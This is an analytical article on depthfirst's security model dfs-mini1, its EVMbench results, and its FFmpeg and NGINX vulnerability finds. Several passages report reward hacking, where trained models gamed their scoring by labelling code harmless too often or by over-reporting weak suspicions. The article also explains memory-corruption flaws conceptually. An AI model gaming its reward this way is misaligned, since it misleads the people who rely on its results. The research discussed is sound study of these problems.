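Under this formula, any suspicion with even a tiny chance of being right is worth reporting. dfs-mini1 learned to report significantly more vulnerabilities per task as training went on. depthfirst acknowledged this and said that somebody eventually has to filter out the false positives. EVMbench doesn't penalise false alarms either, so they didn't lower the model's score there.

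Suppose there were also a penalty of 0.05 for each false alarm. Reporting a suspected flaw that has probability *p* of being real would then change the expected reward by 0.2*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 20%. The agent would therefore not report a suspected flaw that had only a 5% chance of being real.

But it is hard to know which reports to penalize. Human reviewers miss flaws, so a report that matches nothing on their list may describe a real flaw. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) raises this problem for benchmarks. The problem is worse in training, where a mistaken penalty would teach the model to stop reporting flaws that reviewers missed.

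A badly designed reward can also make a model report too few flaws. Nie and colleagues tried GRPO on their own model, which judged whether a piece of code was vulnerable and, if so, named the type of flaw. It got the top score only if it was right about both. After this training, the model missed far more vulnerabilities because it called code harmless too often. They suspect reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. Naming the right type was hard, and "harmless" was an easy answer that was often correct. In depthfirst's audits, by contrast, an agent that reported nothing would score zero.

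Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, also saw reward hacking when they rewarded a model only for correctly saying whether code was vulnerable. They got better results by having another model judge whether the explanation identified the flaw's root cause, though scores varied between judges. Such a reward could stop an agent from earning credit for a lucky guess, but it still requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

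depthfirst's proposed remedy is to train the agent to prove its findings by exploiting them. If a report counted only when it came with a working attack, the 20 weak suspicions would be worth little unless the agent could turn them into attacks. This would also help with the incomplete answer key, because a working attack is good evidence of a flaw whether or not the reviewers listed it. At the time of the announcement, depthfirst described this as the next step on its roadmap.

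*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training of this kind on ordinary software. The agent receives a program and a description of a known bug and must construct an input that triggers it. The difficult part is automatically checking that the input triggers the intended bug and not an unrelated crash. The check must use little compute, and it must be accurate and consistent because its errors feed directly into training. A language model is a poor judge here because it can give different verdicts on the same input.

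Smart contracts suit such a check because a program could run the attack on a private copy of the blockchain and test whether the attacker ends up with somebody else's money. The invoice flaw from the first section would be harder to check. Nothing crashes and no money moves, so someone would have to write a test that specifies who owns each invoice. Requiring proof could also lower recall, as it can in the company's product.

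### Does the training carry over to other software?

depthfirst's customers mostly run ordinary software, so the company also tried dfs-mini1 on Deep Vulnerable Hard, an internal test built from past CVEs in several programming languages. The model had never encountered the test's code, prompts, tools or harness. depthfirst says it did "considerably" better than the untrained gpt-oss-120b, both in a single attempt and when it had three tries (pass@3), but its text puts no number on the gain.

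The company's explanation is that both kinds of work involve the same reasoning, in which the agent follows untrusted input through a system and looks for a missing check. In the invoice flaw, a website sends out any invoice whose number a visitor types, much as a flawed smart contract might pay out from any account a caller names. In both cases, the programmer forgot to check ownership. depthfirst says it read the model's transcripts and found this kind of reasoning rather than memorised patterns. The explanation is plausible but very broad. It also covers a program that writes past the end of its memory because it fails to check an input, and a lending contract that accepts a price the borrower can manipulate. If nearly every vulnerability fits the description, we can't use it to predict which skills should carry over.

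Over-reporting could also explain some of the gain. If Deep Vulnerable Hard counts the flaws found and ignores false alarms, as EVMbench does, a model can score higher by reporting more, without analyzing the code any better. Comparing the two models at an equal number of reports would settle this, or depthfirst could publish both models' precision.

The model may also have become better at searching code in general. Vijay and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own models, which they trained only to locate vulnerabilities. When they tested the largest on finding the code behind ordinary bug reports, it did almost as well as a somewhat larger model trained for that task. Better code search would still benefit depthfirst's customers, though it would have little to do with missing checks.

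The VulnLLM-R paper has the most detailed evidence on transfer. Nie and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights to imitate the reasoning of two larger models about Python, C and C++ code. They also trained a version that gave its answer directly, with no reasoning. They then tested both on types of flaw that were absent from the training data, and on Java, a language that was also absent. The numbers are F1 scores:

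| | Python, all flaws | Python, new types | C, all flaws | C, new types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
| Without reasoning | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

The version without reasoning did better overall on Python and C but much worse on unfamiliar flaws, as one would expect if it had memorised patterns. This supports depthfirst's view that a model can learn to reason about security in a way that works beyond its training examples. Nie and colleagues also found that adding general coding and mathematics problems to the training data did not make the model better at finding vulnerabilities.

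The Java result is less impressive because the model was trained on many similar exercises in C and C++. Those exercises and all the Java test programs came from Juliet, a collection of artificial test cases. The Python test was small, with 142 samples.

Unlike VulnLLM-R, which learned by imitation, dfs-mini1 learned by reinforcement. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) offers some evidence that skills learned this way also carry over to unfamiliar code. It compared several ways to train models to name the type of flaw in Python code, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, was the only one whose performance held up when the test code differed from the training code.

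However, all these experiments began with ordinary software, not smart contracts, and stayed within it. They make depthfirst's result believable but give little idea of how large the gain should be. depthfirst took the result as a reason to continue with more computing power, a wider variety of tasks and a larger base model.

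## What the smart-contract test showed

depthfirst's main evidence for dfs-mini1 is its result on EVMbench, a public test of how well AI agents find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released the test on 18 February 2026, six weeks before depthfirst's announcement. EVM stands for Ethereum Virtual Machine, the system that runs smart contracts on Ethereum and many other blockchains.

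### How EVMbench works

At launch, EVMbench contained 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, all serious enough that someone could lose money. Most came from Code4rena, which runs contests where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. Several others came from audits of Tempo, a blockchain for payments, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Yukseloglu (2026) adds in *EVMbench* that some tasks use unreleased contracts, so those flaws should not have appeared in models' training data.

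Agents can take the test in three modes. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the number of flaws in each and the best scores at launch:

| Mode | The agent's task | Grading | Flaws | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Read the code and report its flaws | A language model compares the report with the auditors' list | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
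| Patch | Change the code to remove the flaws | The attack must fail and the contract must still work | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | Steal the money on a private test blockchain | A program checks where the money went | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

depthfirst used only the detect mode. There, the agent works without internet access and writes one report per audit. GPT-5 then acts as judge and decides, for each flaw on the auditors' list, whether the report contains it. Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) describes the rule: the two descriptions must concern the same underlying flaw in the same code path, and the same fix must remove both. An agent that names the right function but the wrong problem gets nothing.

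The judge seems reliable. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, gave it altered versions of the auditors' findings. It accepted all 120 that were still correct and only 3 of the 120 incorrect ones.

The bigger problem is that a report matching nothing on the list has no effect on the score, so the detect mode measures recall but not precision. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot reliably tell whether such a report is a false alarm or a real flaw that the auditors missed.

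Detection looked like the most useful skill to improve, because agents that knew where to look could usually exploit or repair the flaw, at least on these tasks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints about a flaw's location raised the success rate from 63% to 96% for attacks and from 39% to 94% for repairs.

### Scores since the launch

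Peng and colleagues repeated the detect test in early March with 26 combinations of model, harness and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 again came first, with 47.5%. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to five percentage points, enough to change its rank by several places.

Scores then rose quickly. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested models available in late May. GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.7%. When the agents could also open a library of 83 auditing "skills", which are folders of instructions and reference material, GPT-5.5 reached 80.8%. These appear to be the latest scores on the test, and they do not include the stronger models released in the autumn.

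The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much luck affects a score. Opus 4.8 never opened a skill, yet it found 64 flaws with the library available and 62 without it, so a lead of two flaws means very little.

A simple count also treats every flaw as equally important. EVMbench's second measure adds up the prize money attached to the flaws an agent finds. Cantina notes that the ten most valuable flaws account for about 73% of the total. In Gao and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 found just over half of the flaws, but those flaws carried only 26% of the prize money.

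### What depthfirst claimed

depthfirst gave dfs-mini1 eight attempts at each audit, or pass@8. At that setting, depthfirst says, the model detected more flaws than every frontier model it evaluated, at a total cost 10 to 30 times lower. The total covers the tokens from all the attempts. depthfirst attributes the saving to shorter runs and to the low price of the underlying model, gpt-oss-120b, which it puts at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. Its text does not give dfs-mini1's score, the size of its lead or the names of the models it beat.

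It is also unclear whether the frontier models got one attempt or eight. A single dfs-mini1 run cost between 1/80 and 1/240 as much as a frontier run if they got one, and between 1/10 and 1/30 as much if they got eight. Comparing one frontier run with eight dfs-mini1 runs would still be fair for a buyer with a fixed budget, but it would not show that dfs-mini1 is better at finding flaws, since the frontier models would also have found more with extra attempts.

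depthfirst calls the result "Pareto optimal" on cost and performance. A tool is Pareto optimal if no other tool in the comparison beats it on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. Take three imaginary tools:

| | Flaws found | Cost | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool C | 20% | $5 | Yes, because nothing is cheaper |
| Tool D | 50% | $100 | Yes, because nothing finds more |
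| Tool E | 45% | $200 | No, because Tool D finds more and costs less |

Tool C qualifies for the label even though it misses 80% of the flaws. The cheapest tool in a comparison always qualifies, unless another costs the same and finds more. The label alone is therefore a weak claim for a model built to be cheap. The pass@8 result is much stronger because it puts dfs-mini1 ahead of every evaluated frontier model on both measures.

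### How eight runs make one score

In many tests, pass@k overstates how useful a model is. A model that writes eight programs gets full credit if one works, but a user would still have to work out which one. Detection avoids this problem because the eight reports can be combined into one. The score counts every known flaw that at least one run found. A customer could receive all of those findings, but would also receive every false alarm from the eight runs.

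Suppose a program has five real flaws, and each run has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the runs are independent, at least one of eight runs will find a given flaw about 94% of the time, since the chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. Suppose also that each run adds six new false reports. That number is realistic, because Opus 4.8 averaged about six reports per audit that matched nothing on the list in Gao and colleagues' test.

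| Runs | Real flaws found, on average | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 12 | 51% | 18% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 24 | 76% | 14% |
| 8 | 4.7 | 48 | 94% | 9% |

After eight runs, the list has about 53 items, of which about five are real flaws. The later runs find especially few real flaws relative to false reports. The eighth adds, on average, 0.12 real flaws and six false reports, or about 49 false reports for each new flaw. It still looks worthwhile on EVMbench, because another run can raise the score but can't lower it.

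Real runs are less independent than this, because some flaws are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. All 26 of the agents that Peng and colleagues tested succeeded on one audit, while none found either flaw in another. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each run finds two of them with probability 0.9, four with probability 0.3 and the other four never. The average is still 0.3, but eight runs now find only 58% of the flaws, because more runs don't help with the last four.

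In the ABSENTIA experiment from the first section, five runs raised recall only from 68% to 75%, whereas independent runs would have raised it above 99%. Repeated runs probably helped dfs-mini1 more than that, since a weaker single run leaves more room for improvement, but probably much less than the formula for independent runs would suggest.

False reports overlap too, because a model that misreads a function once is likely to misread it again. The overlap would make the combined list shorter than 53 items, but harder to clean up. If every false report were new, depthfirst could keep only the findings that appeared in at least two runs. In the example, this would remove all 48 false reports and still keep 3.7 of the five real flaws. When the model repeats its mistakes, many false reports also appear in at least two runs and stay on the list.

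Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes how a security team at the Ethereum Foundation ran many agents on Ethereum's own code. The agents found real bugs, but most candidates were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and the team was surprised by how much of the work went into separating the real bugs from the rest. The team accepts a finding only if a program reproduces the failure on the real code. Even this test can mislead, because some of the agents' programs cause a crash only in a debugging version of the software, or start from an internal value that no attacker could produce.

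The depthfirst platform tries each attack before it reports a flaw, so depthfirst uses computing time to do much of the work of separating real flaws from false alarms. A customer who used the model alone would need staff to do that work. The total that depthfirst compared with the frontier models' costs includes neither the computing time nor the staff time.

### Old audits and disputed labels

Two weeks after the launch, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts and maintains a widely used library of contract code, published a review that made two criticisms of EVMbench.

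The first was contamination, meaning that a model's training data may have included the answers. Most of the audits date from 2024 and 2025, and their reports were public. OpenZeppelin gives a training cutoff of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 audits predate August 2025. Cutting off internet access during the test prevents an agent from looking up a report, but not from using one it was trained on.

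Contamination probably did not help dfs-mini1 much against its rivals. Its base model, gpt-oss-120b, may have been trained on some of the reports, but newer frontier models could have been trained on at least as many, which if anything should have made them harder to beat.

Memorisation may not have affected the scores much. Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases with a valid grade, or 65%, which is higher than its score on EVMbench. The two sets of tasks are not equally hard, so this does not rule out memorisation, but a model that relied mainly on memory should have done much worse. Five agents also tried to exploit the flaws in all 22 cases, under stricter conditions than EVMbench's, and none made a profit.

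OpenZeppelin's second criticism was that at least four of the 120 flaws are not flaws. All four come from the Tempo code:

- An attacker supposedly drains a pool by asking for a withdrawal again before the first one finishes. In fact the contract subtracts every withdrawal, and if the total exceeds what the attacker owns, it cancels them all.
- An attacker supposedly reuses a signed payment voucher on a second network. The signature covers the identity of the network, so it is invalid elsewhere.
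- A subtraction supposedly goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number. The contract's version of the Solidity language stops the transaction when this happens.
- A trader supposedly cancels one order twice and gets two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract refuses to cancel an order without one.

OpenZeppelin looked only at audits from after August 2025, to avoid contamination, so the errors it found were in the tasks that models were least likely to have memorised. It did not review the older tasks, which may contain more errors.

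OpenAI and Paradigm do not appear to have replied publicly. OpenAI's page now lists 117 vulnerabilities and a top exploit score of 71.0%, down from 120 and 72.2% at launch, with no explanation. The change may be a response to OpenZeppelin's review, but the counts don't match, since OpenZeppelin disputed four vulnerabilities and the total fell by three.

Four wrong labels can move one system relative to another by just over three percentage points. That could reverse a close result, and readers can't tell whether this one was close without knowing the size of dfs-mini1's lead. The errors may also favour dfs-mini1. Repeated withdrawals, reused signatures and arithmetic overflow are textbook problems, and an agent that flags anything resembling one is more likely to report a flaw that isn't there. depthfirst's training encouraged this over-reporting.

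### Another specialised system

Nethermind, a blockchain engineering and security company, published a result for its own AI auditor, AuditAgent, a week after depthfirst's announcement. Nethermind reported that AuditAgent found 67% of EVMbench's flaws, compared with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure is about ten percentage points higher than the best result Peng and colleagues measured for that model, which again shows how much a score depends on the setup.

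Unlike depthfirst, Nethermind also said how many reports its system made. AuditAgent first produces a long list of suspected flaws and then filters it. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the totals before and after the filter, and the other numbers below follow from them:

| | Reports | Reports per audit | Recall | Known flaws found | Share of reports that match a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
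| Before the filter | 3,230 | 81 | 74% | about 89 | 3% |
| After the filter | 798 | 20 | 67% | about 80 | 10% |

The filter removed 2,432 reports and lost about eight known flaws. Reading those reports would have taken over 400 hours at the 10 to 20 minutes per alarm that Tencent's developers needed. Most customers would accept missing those flaws to avoid that much work. On EVMbench, however, the filter only lowered AuditAgent's score, so a company that cared only about its ranking would have switched it off.

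AuditAgent's result supports depthfirst's view that a specialised system can do much better than a general model of the same period. But GPT-5.5, a general model that OpenAI released sixteen days after Nethermind's first post, roughly matched AuditAgent's recall with far fewer reports. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 found 79 of the flaws with 274 reports, while AuditAgent needed 798 to find about 80. Some of AuditAgent's extra reports may describe less serious flaws, which EVMbench tells its agents to ignore.

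### What the saving is worth

The test gives good reason to think that depthfirst made it cheap to find flaws. The base model's price is low, training made the runs effective enough to be worth repeating, and the cost comparison includes the repeats. That comparison covers only the cost of running the model, not training it, and is limited to the frontier models of March 2026. Two months later, GPT-5.5 scored 65.8%, about 20 points above the best launch score, and depthfirst's text includes no comparable score.

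But running a model was already a small part of the cost of an audit. In November 2026, Mohamad Mansouri of the auditing firm Dedaub described in *AI Smart Contract Audit* a test of AI agents on eight of the firm's past audits. He reported that a single prompt to a flagship model cost about $13 to $22 per 10,000 lines of code. A tool 10 to 30 times cheaper would save at most about $21. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, spending 10 to 20 minutes checking a false alarm costs $17 to $33, so one extra false alarm per 10,000 lines could cancel the saving.

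Checking reports with software costs less than having engineers check them, but more than finding the suspected flaws in the first place. OpenAnt, the system that writes and runs attacks, cost under $8 for each suspected flaw it tested, including the cost of finding it. At that rate, testing the 53 items in the worked example would cost about $400. Low running costs matter most to a company that scans its code after every change, but only if most scans produce few new alarms.

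The most important missing number is dfs-mini1's precision, a measure depthfirst included in its later benchmark, dfbench. In Gao and colleagues' tests, between 9% and 33% of the agents' reports matched a known flaw. These figures understate true precision because the auditors' lists are incomplete. When Mansouri and colleagues checked the agents' most severe findings by hand, they confirmed 16 serious flaws that Dedaub's auditors had missed, in addition to the 61 in the original reports. Some of dfs-mini1's extra reports may also be real flaws, but someone would have to check them.

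## The flaws found in FFmpeg and NGINX, May and June 2026

EVMbench tests a model on flaws that auditors have already listed. In the spring of 2026, depthfirst attempted the harder task of finding new flaws in two open-source programs that people had been examining for decades. Its platform found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg, which processes video and audio, and four in NGINX, a web server. These findings are better evidence than the benchmark score because the programs' own maintainers judged whether most of the flaws were real.

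### FFmpeg and its 21 flaws

Video files store pictures in compressed form, and a program needs a decoder to reconstruct them. FFmpeg has decoders for hundreds of formats, and browsers, phones and streaming services rely on it. It has roughly 1.5 million lines of C, according to depthfirst's *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*.

C does not stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. Suppose a file's header lists 100 bytes of sound, so the decoder reserves 100 bytes, but the file contains 150. If the decoder doesn't check the length, the last 50 bytes overwrite whatever is next to the reserved block. Usually the program crashes, but sometimes an attacker who chooses those 50 bytes can make it run the attacker's commands. The victim may not have to open the file, since many applications process videos automatically to show a preview.

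In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which researchers have fuzzed for two decades. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that FFmpeg decodes each frame in separate pieces called slices, which it numbers, and reserves one number to mean "no slice here". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. A frame with tens of thousands reaches the reserved number, and the decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real slice and writes outside its memory. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

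On 12 May depthfirst announced 12 more FFmpeg flaws, some in code from 2009. It said its platform had found and verified them and written the patches, which the maintainers then applied. In June the count rose to 21, and depthfirst said that several had been there for 15 to 20 years. The affected parts of FFmpeg included the TS demuxer, which separates the picture and sound of a broadcast stream, and the decoder for VP9, a common format for web video.

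Eight of the 21 flaws had CVE numbers when depthfirst published its list. A flaw without a number can still be real, because maintainers often fix flaws without publishing an advisory. The number of patched flaws is less clear. The company said that maintainers had applied the patches for the 12 flaws from May. If the 21 include those 12, that statement doesn't cover the other nine.

depthfirst also built a demonstration for one flaw that gives an attacker what it calls a "RCE exploit primitive". RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands on somebody else's computer, and a primitive is one building block of such an attack. Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* went further and described full remote code execution by anyone able to deliver a single small packet. depthfirst's own wording is more cautious. The flaw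 mainly threatens services that open video streams from addresses outsiders can influence, which is still a serious problem for the companies that run them.

### $1,000 against $10,000

depthfirst put the cost of its FFmpeg scan at about $1,000 and compared it with the roughly $10,000 that Anthropic had spent scanning FFmpeg with Mythos:

| | Anthropic | depthfirst |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | "Previous-generation models", not named |
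| Reported cost | About $10,000 | About $1,000 |
| Method | Several hundred runs, each focused on one file | Agents that map the code, then test many suspicions in parallel |
| Flaws found | Several, with no total published | 21 |
| Proof | An input that makes FFmpeg crash | An input that triggers the flaw |

In May, depthfirst's count was 12 flaws for a reported $1,000, or about $83 each. The count later rose to 21 with no change in reported spending, so the cost per flaw fell by over 40%, to about $48. The count probably rose because some findings took longer to confirm or publish.

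Anthropic's early count was incomplete for the same reason. Three of its other finds had been fixed by April, and many more were still going through private disclosure. Without a total, nobody outside Anthropic can work out its cost per flaw. Mythos would have needed to find about 210 flaws to match depthfirst's $48 per flaw. Each run normally ended with one bug report or none, so a large share of the several hundred runs would each have had to find a different flaw. That seems unlikely, so depthfirst's scan was probably cheaper per flaw.

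Both figures seem to cover only computing, not the engineers who built depthfirst's harness or the security firms that Anthropic pays to check its findings. They may also leave out failed attempts. In Carlini and colleagues' search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the run that found the worst flaw cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. Nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If depthfirst scanned FFmpeg several times while improving its harness and counted only the last scan, its $1,000 figure also understates the cost of the search.

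The two scans may not have covered the same code either. Anthropic first had Mythos rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, then started with the highest-rated files. It did several hundred runs, each on one file, which may have left many files unread. The first results were in the decoders for H.264, H.265 and AV1, which are among the most common video formats. Mythos did reach some obscure code, at least eventually. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-4YJK1P9J · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a flaw in the reader for DHAV, a format used by security cameras. Some of the flaws depthfirst found may therefore be in files that Mythos never opened. A customer would still count those as missed, but they are weak evidence of which system reads code better.

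A later scan can also find flaws that an earlier one missed without being any better. Suppose FFmpeg contained 100 flaws, and two scans each independently had a 30% chance of finding any given one. Each scan would find about 30, but about 21 of Scan B's would be new, because Scan A would have missed 70% of them. The company that ran Scan B could truthfully announce that it had found 21 flaws that Scan A missed. If Scan B had run first, the company that ran Scan A could have made the same announcement.

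The number of flaws that both scans found would be more informative. Biologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same formula works for flaws:

*estimated total = (flaws in Scan A × flaws in Scan B) ÷ flaws in both*

In the example, the overlap would be about nine, and 30 × 30 ÷ 9 gives the correct total of 100. With real scans the estimate would probably be too low, because different models tend to find the same easy flaws. depthfirst set out to test whether its agents could rediscover what Mythos and Big Sleep, Google's vulnerability-finding agent, had found. The overlap from that test would be a better measure of its system's recall than the 21 new flaws are.

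It is also unclear whether Mythos missed all 21 flaws. depthfirst said when it announced its open-source programme that the first 12 "remained" after Anthropic's scans, but a flaw that Anthropic had found would also remain until somebody patched it. As of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found across all projects, and Anthropic had a long queue of findings it had not yet reported. Some of depthfirst's flaws could have been in that queue.

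Anthropic's records may eventually settle whether Mythos found any of depthfirst's 21 flaws first. For each finding it reports or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the description without revealing it. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the description has not changed. If one of the 21 flaws appears in these records with a date earlier than depthfirst's, Mythos found it first.

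### Which models found them

depthfirst's press release gives the credit mainly to its harness. Mithani said in it that the company could use progress in general models to train its own, but that "the major advantage comes from the full system around them". The technical post compares the system with a coding agent that might use the same underlying model, and says that depthfirst worked with the models available to it, which did not include Mythos.

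Forbes' *This Startup’s AI Found Critical Vulnerabilities That Anthropic’s Mythos Missed* (2026) gave a different account on the same day, crediting depthfirst's "own AI model" with the finds and reporting Mithani's explanation that the company optimises its models for one task. depthfirst's *Open Defense Initiative*, which announced the open-source programme, also mentions custom models as one part of a larger system, but does not link them to the FFmpeg scan. The press release is more specific, and "previous-generation models" would be an odd description of dfs-mini1, which was six weeks old. Older general models from other companies most likely did the main work, though depthfirst has not confirmed which ones.

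If so, the FFmpeg result is evidence that depthfirst's harness helped, but not that training its own model did. As in its commercial product, depthfirst's agents mapped the code and tested each suspected flaw before reporting it. Anthropic deliberately used a much simpler harness, putting Mythos in a sealed container with the code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability.

Still, nobody ran the same model in both harnesses, so the older models may account for more of the result than depthfirst says. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding memory errors. In tests on about a thousand open-source projects, it produced a basic crash in over 150 cases. Mythos's biggest lead was in turning flaws into attacks, which a contest to find crashes in FFmpeg doesn't test. Mythos wrote 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox, while Opus 4.6 wrote two in several hundred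 attempts.

An agent can also check its guesses about memory flaws cheaply and with almost no false alarms, because a tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program as soon as it touches memory it should not. No such tool exists for the invoice flaw in the first section, so the $48 figure is a poor guide to what depthfirst's business customers would pay to find flaws of that type.

### NGINX Rift

depthfirst made its NGINX findings public on 13 May, the day after the first FFmpeg announcement. NGINX receives visitors' requests and passes them to the right website or application. It serves more than 225 million websites, according to Ohfeld and Schwartz (2026), in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX*. F5, an American networking company, oversees its development and sells a commercial version.

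The search began with a conversation between two depthfirst engineers about the weakest point in their own systems. Almost everything was on a private network except one web service, so one of them decided to examine the server software behind it. depthfirst's *NGINX Rift* gives the timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 April | The platform scans NGINX for six hours and reports five memory errors |
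| 21 April | depthfirst reports all five privately |
| 24 April | The NGINX team confirms four |
| 28 April | depthfirst tells the team it has a working attack for the worst one |
| 5 May | depthfirst shares the attack |
| 13 May | F5 publishes its advisory and patches, and depthfirst its analysis and attack code |

The whole process took 25 days and followed the usual procedure for private disclosure. Four confirmed reports out of five is a precision of 80%, though five reports are too few to draw much from. The confirmed flaws differ a lot in severity:

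| Flaw | Severity, out of 10 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42945 | 9.2 | NGINX writes past the end of a block of memory while changing a web address |
| CVE-2026-42946 | 8.3 | It miscalculates a length as about a terabyte and crashes |
| CVE-2026-40701 | 6.3 | It uses memory that it has already released |
| CVE-2026-42934 | 6.3 | It reads two bytes from before the start of a block |

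depthfirst named the first one NGINX Rift. It concerns rules that administrators write to redirect old web addresses to new ones. To apply such a rule, NGINX goes through the new text twice. The first pass measures the text, so that NGINX can reserve exactly enough memory, and the second pass writes it there. Some characters, such as the plus sign, have a special meaning in web addresses, and NGINX sometimes has to replace each of them with a three-character code.

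One rule could turn the replacement on, and NGINX failed to turn it off before the next rule. The measuring pass started with the replacement off and counted each special character as one byte, while the writing pass still had it on and wrote three. For a text of 20 characters, five of them special, NGINX would reserve 20 bytes and write 30, and the last ten would overwrite memory outside the reserved space.

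The mistake dates from 2008, and it probably survived for 18 years partly because each pass is reasonable by itself. A reader has to notice that a setting from one rule is still active in the next, and that only one of the two passes uses it. A fuzzer would need both the right combination of rules in the configuration and a request with special characters, and fuzzers usually vary the requests much more than the configuration. An agent that follows data from one function to another has a better chance of finding the mistake than a person who reviews one function at a time.

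### What an attacker could do with it

By default, an attacker could crash one of the worker processes that handle requests. F5 says in its advisory that the overflow may make the worker restart (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *NGINX ngx_http_rewrite_module vulnerability CVE-2026-42945*). One restart does little harm, but repeated requests can keep the workers crashing and take down every site on the server. Only servers whose rules fit the pattern are vulnerable.

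According to F5, an attacker could also run commands on the server if address space layout randomization (ASLR) was turned off. ASLR places the parts of a program at unpredictable positions in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which addresses to target. Modern operating systems normally have it on. depthfirst's demonstration needed it off, a condition stated at the start of the technical post. On its summary page for the flaw, the company omitted this condition and wrote that a single request "achieves remote code execution", which was an overstatement for most servers.

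The flaw is rated critical, at 9.2, under version 4.0 of the standard severity score, but high, at 8.1, under version 3.1.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)* reports that decoy servers run by VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, recorded the first attempts to exploit the NGINX flaw on 16 May, three days after its disclosure. About 5.7 million servers on the internet ran a version that might be vulnerable, but VulnCheck thought that far fewer had the rules needed for an attack. CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's centre for computer security incidents, lists the flaw as exploited from 19 May, based on one public report. Its entry notes that the US agency CISA had not yet added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack.

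Three days is much shorter than the 43 days that organisations in Verizon's study took to patch a typical vulnerability. depthfirst made the gap more dangerous by publishing its attack code on the same day as the patch. The code saved less skilled attackers the work of deriving an attack from the patch, which skilled attackers could have done anyway. It also let administrators test their own servers, but depthfirst would have lost little except some publicity by waiting a few weeks.

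The scan missed some flaws. F5's May release fixed six vulnerabilities, two of which are not on depthfirst's list. *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers published five more in November, with working attacks. *F5 Patches Critical NGINX2Root Flaws as PoC Exploits Go Public* (Arghire, 2026) counts 22 patched vulnerabilities in F5's November release, including those five, which F5 rated critical. At least one had been in NGINX since 2015, so it was there when depthfirst scanned the code in April.

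It is better to treat an AI scan, whether by depthfirst or Anthropic, as a sample of a program's flaws. The November researchers could use the reasoning in the FFmpeg announcement to claim that they beat depthfirst, but that would be a little unfair because they came later and probably had better models. depthfirst's six-hour scan still found a serious flaw that people had overlooked for 18 years.

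### The Open Defense Initiative

On 12 May depthfirst also promised up to $5 million in credits for its platform to open-source projects that many other systems depend on. The first to join included the maintainers of FFmpeg, Envoy (which routes traffic between services) and Kata Containers (which isolates programs from each other).

A tool that finds vulnerabilities is just as useful to an attacker, so depthfirst checks who is applying. An applicant needs an email address tied to the project, a visible role in it and a public statement that the request is genuine. A second maintainer must also confirm the request.

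The credits cost depthfirst only the computing that maintainers use, and they bring the company publicity and experience with difficult code. At the $1,000 depthfirst reports for its FFmpeg scan, $5 million in credits would cover 5,000 scans of that size, or fewer if depthfirst counts credits at customer prices. Anthropic's equivalent offer in April was much larger, with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

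Joining is voluntary, so maintainers can choose a time when they are able to deal with the results. But depthfirst also said it was analysing 14 other projects on its own initiative, including Linux, OpenSSH and the file-transfer tool curl.

### Are the reports a gift or a burden?

Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and for each report they have to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, fix it without breaking anything else and publish a new version. FFmpeg's developers have complained that many people want to publish flaws in their software but very few offer to fix them. Some of those flaws are in code for formats that hardly anybody uses, such as one from a 1990s video game.

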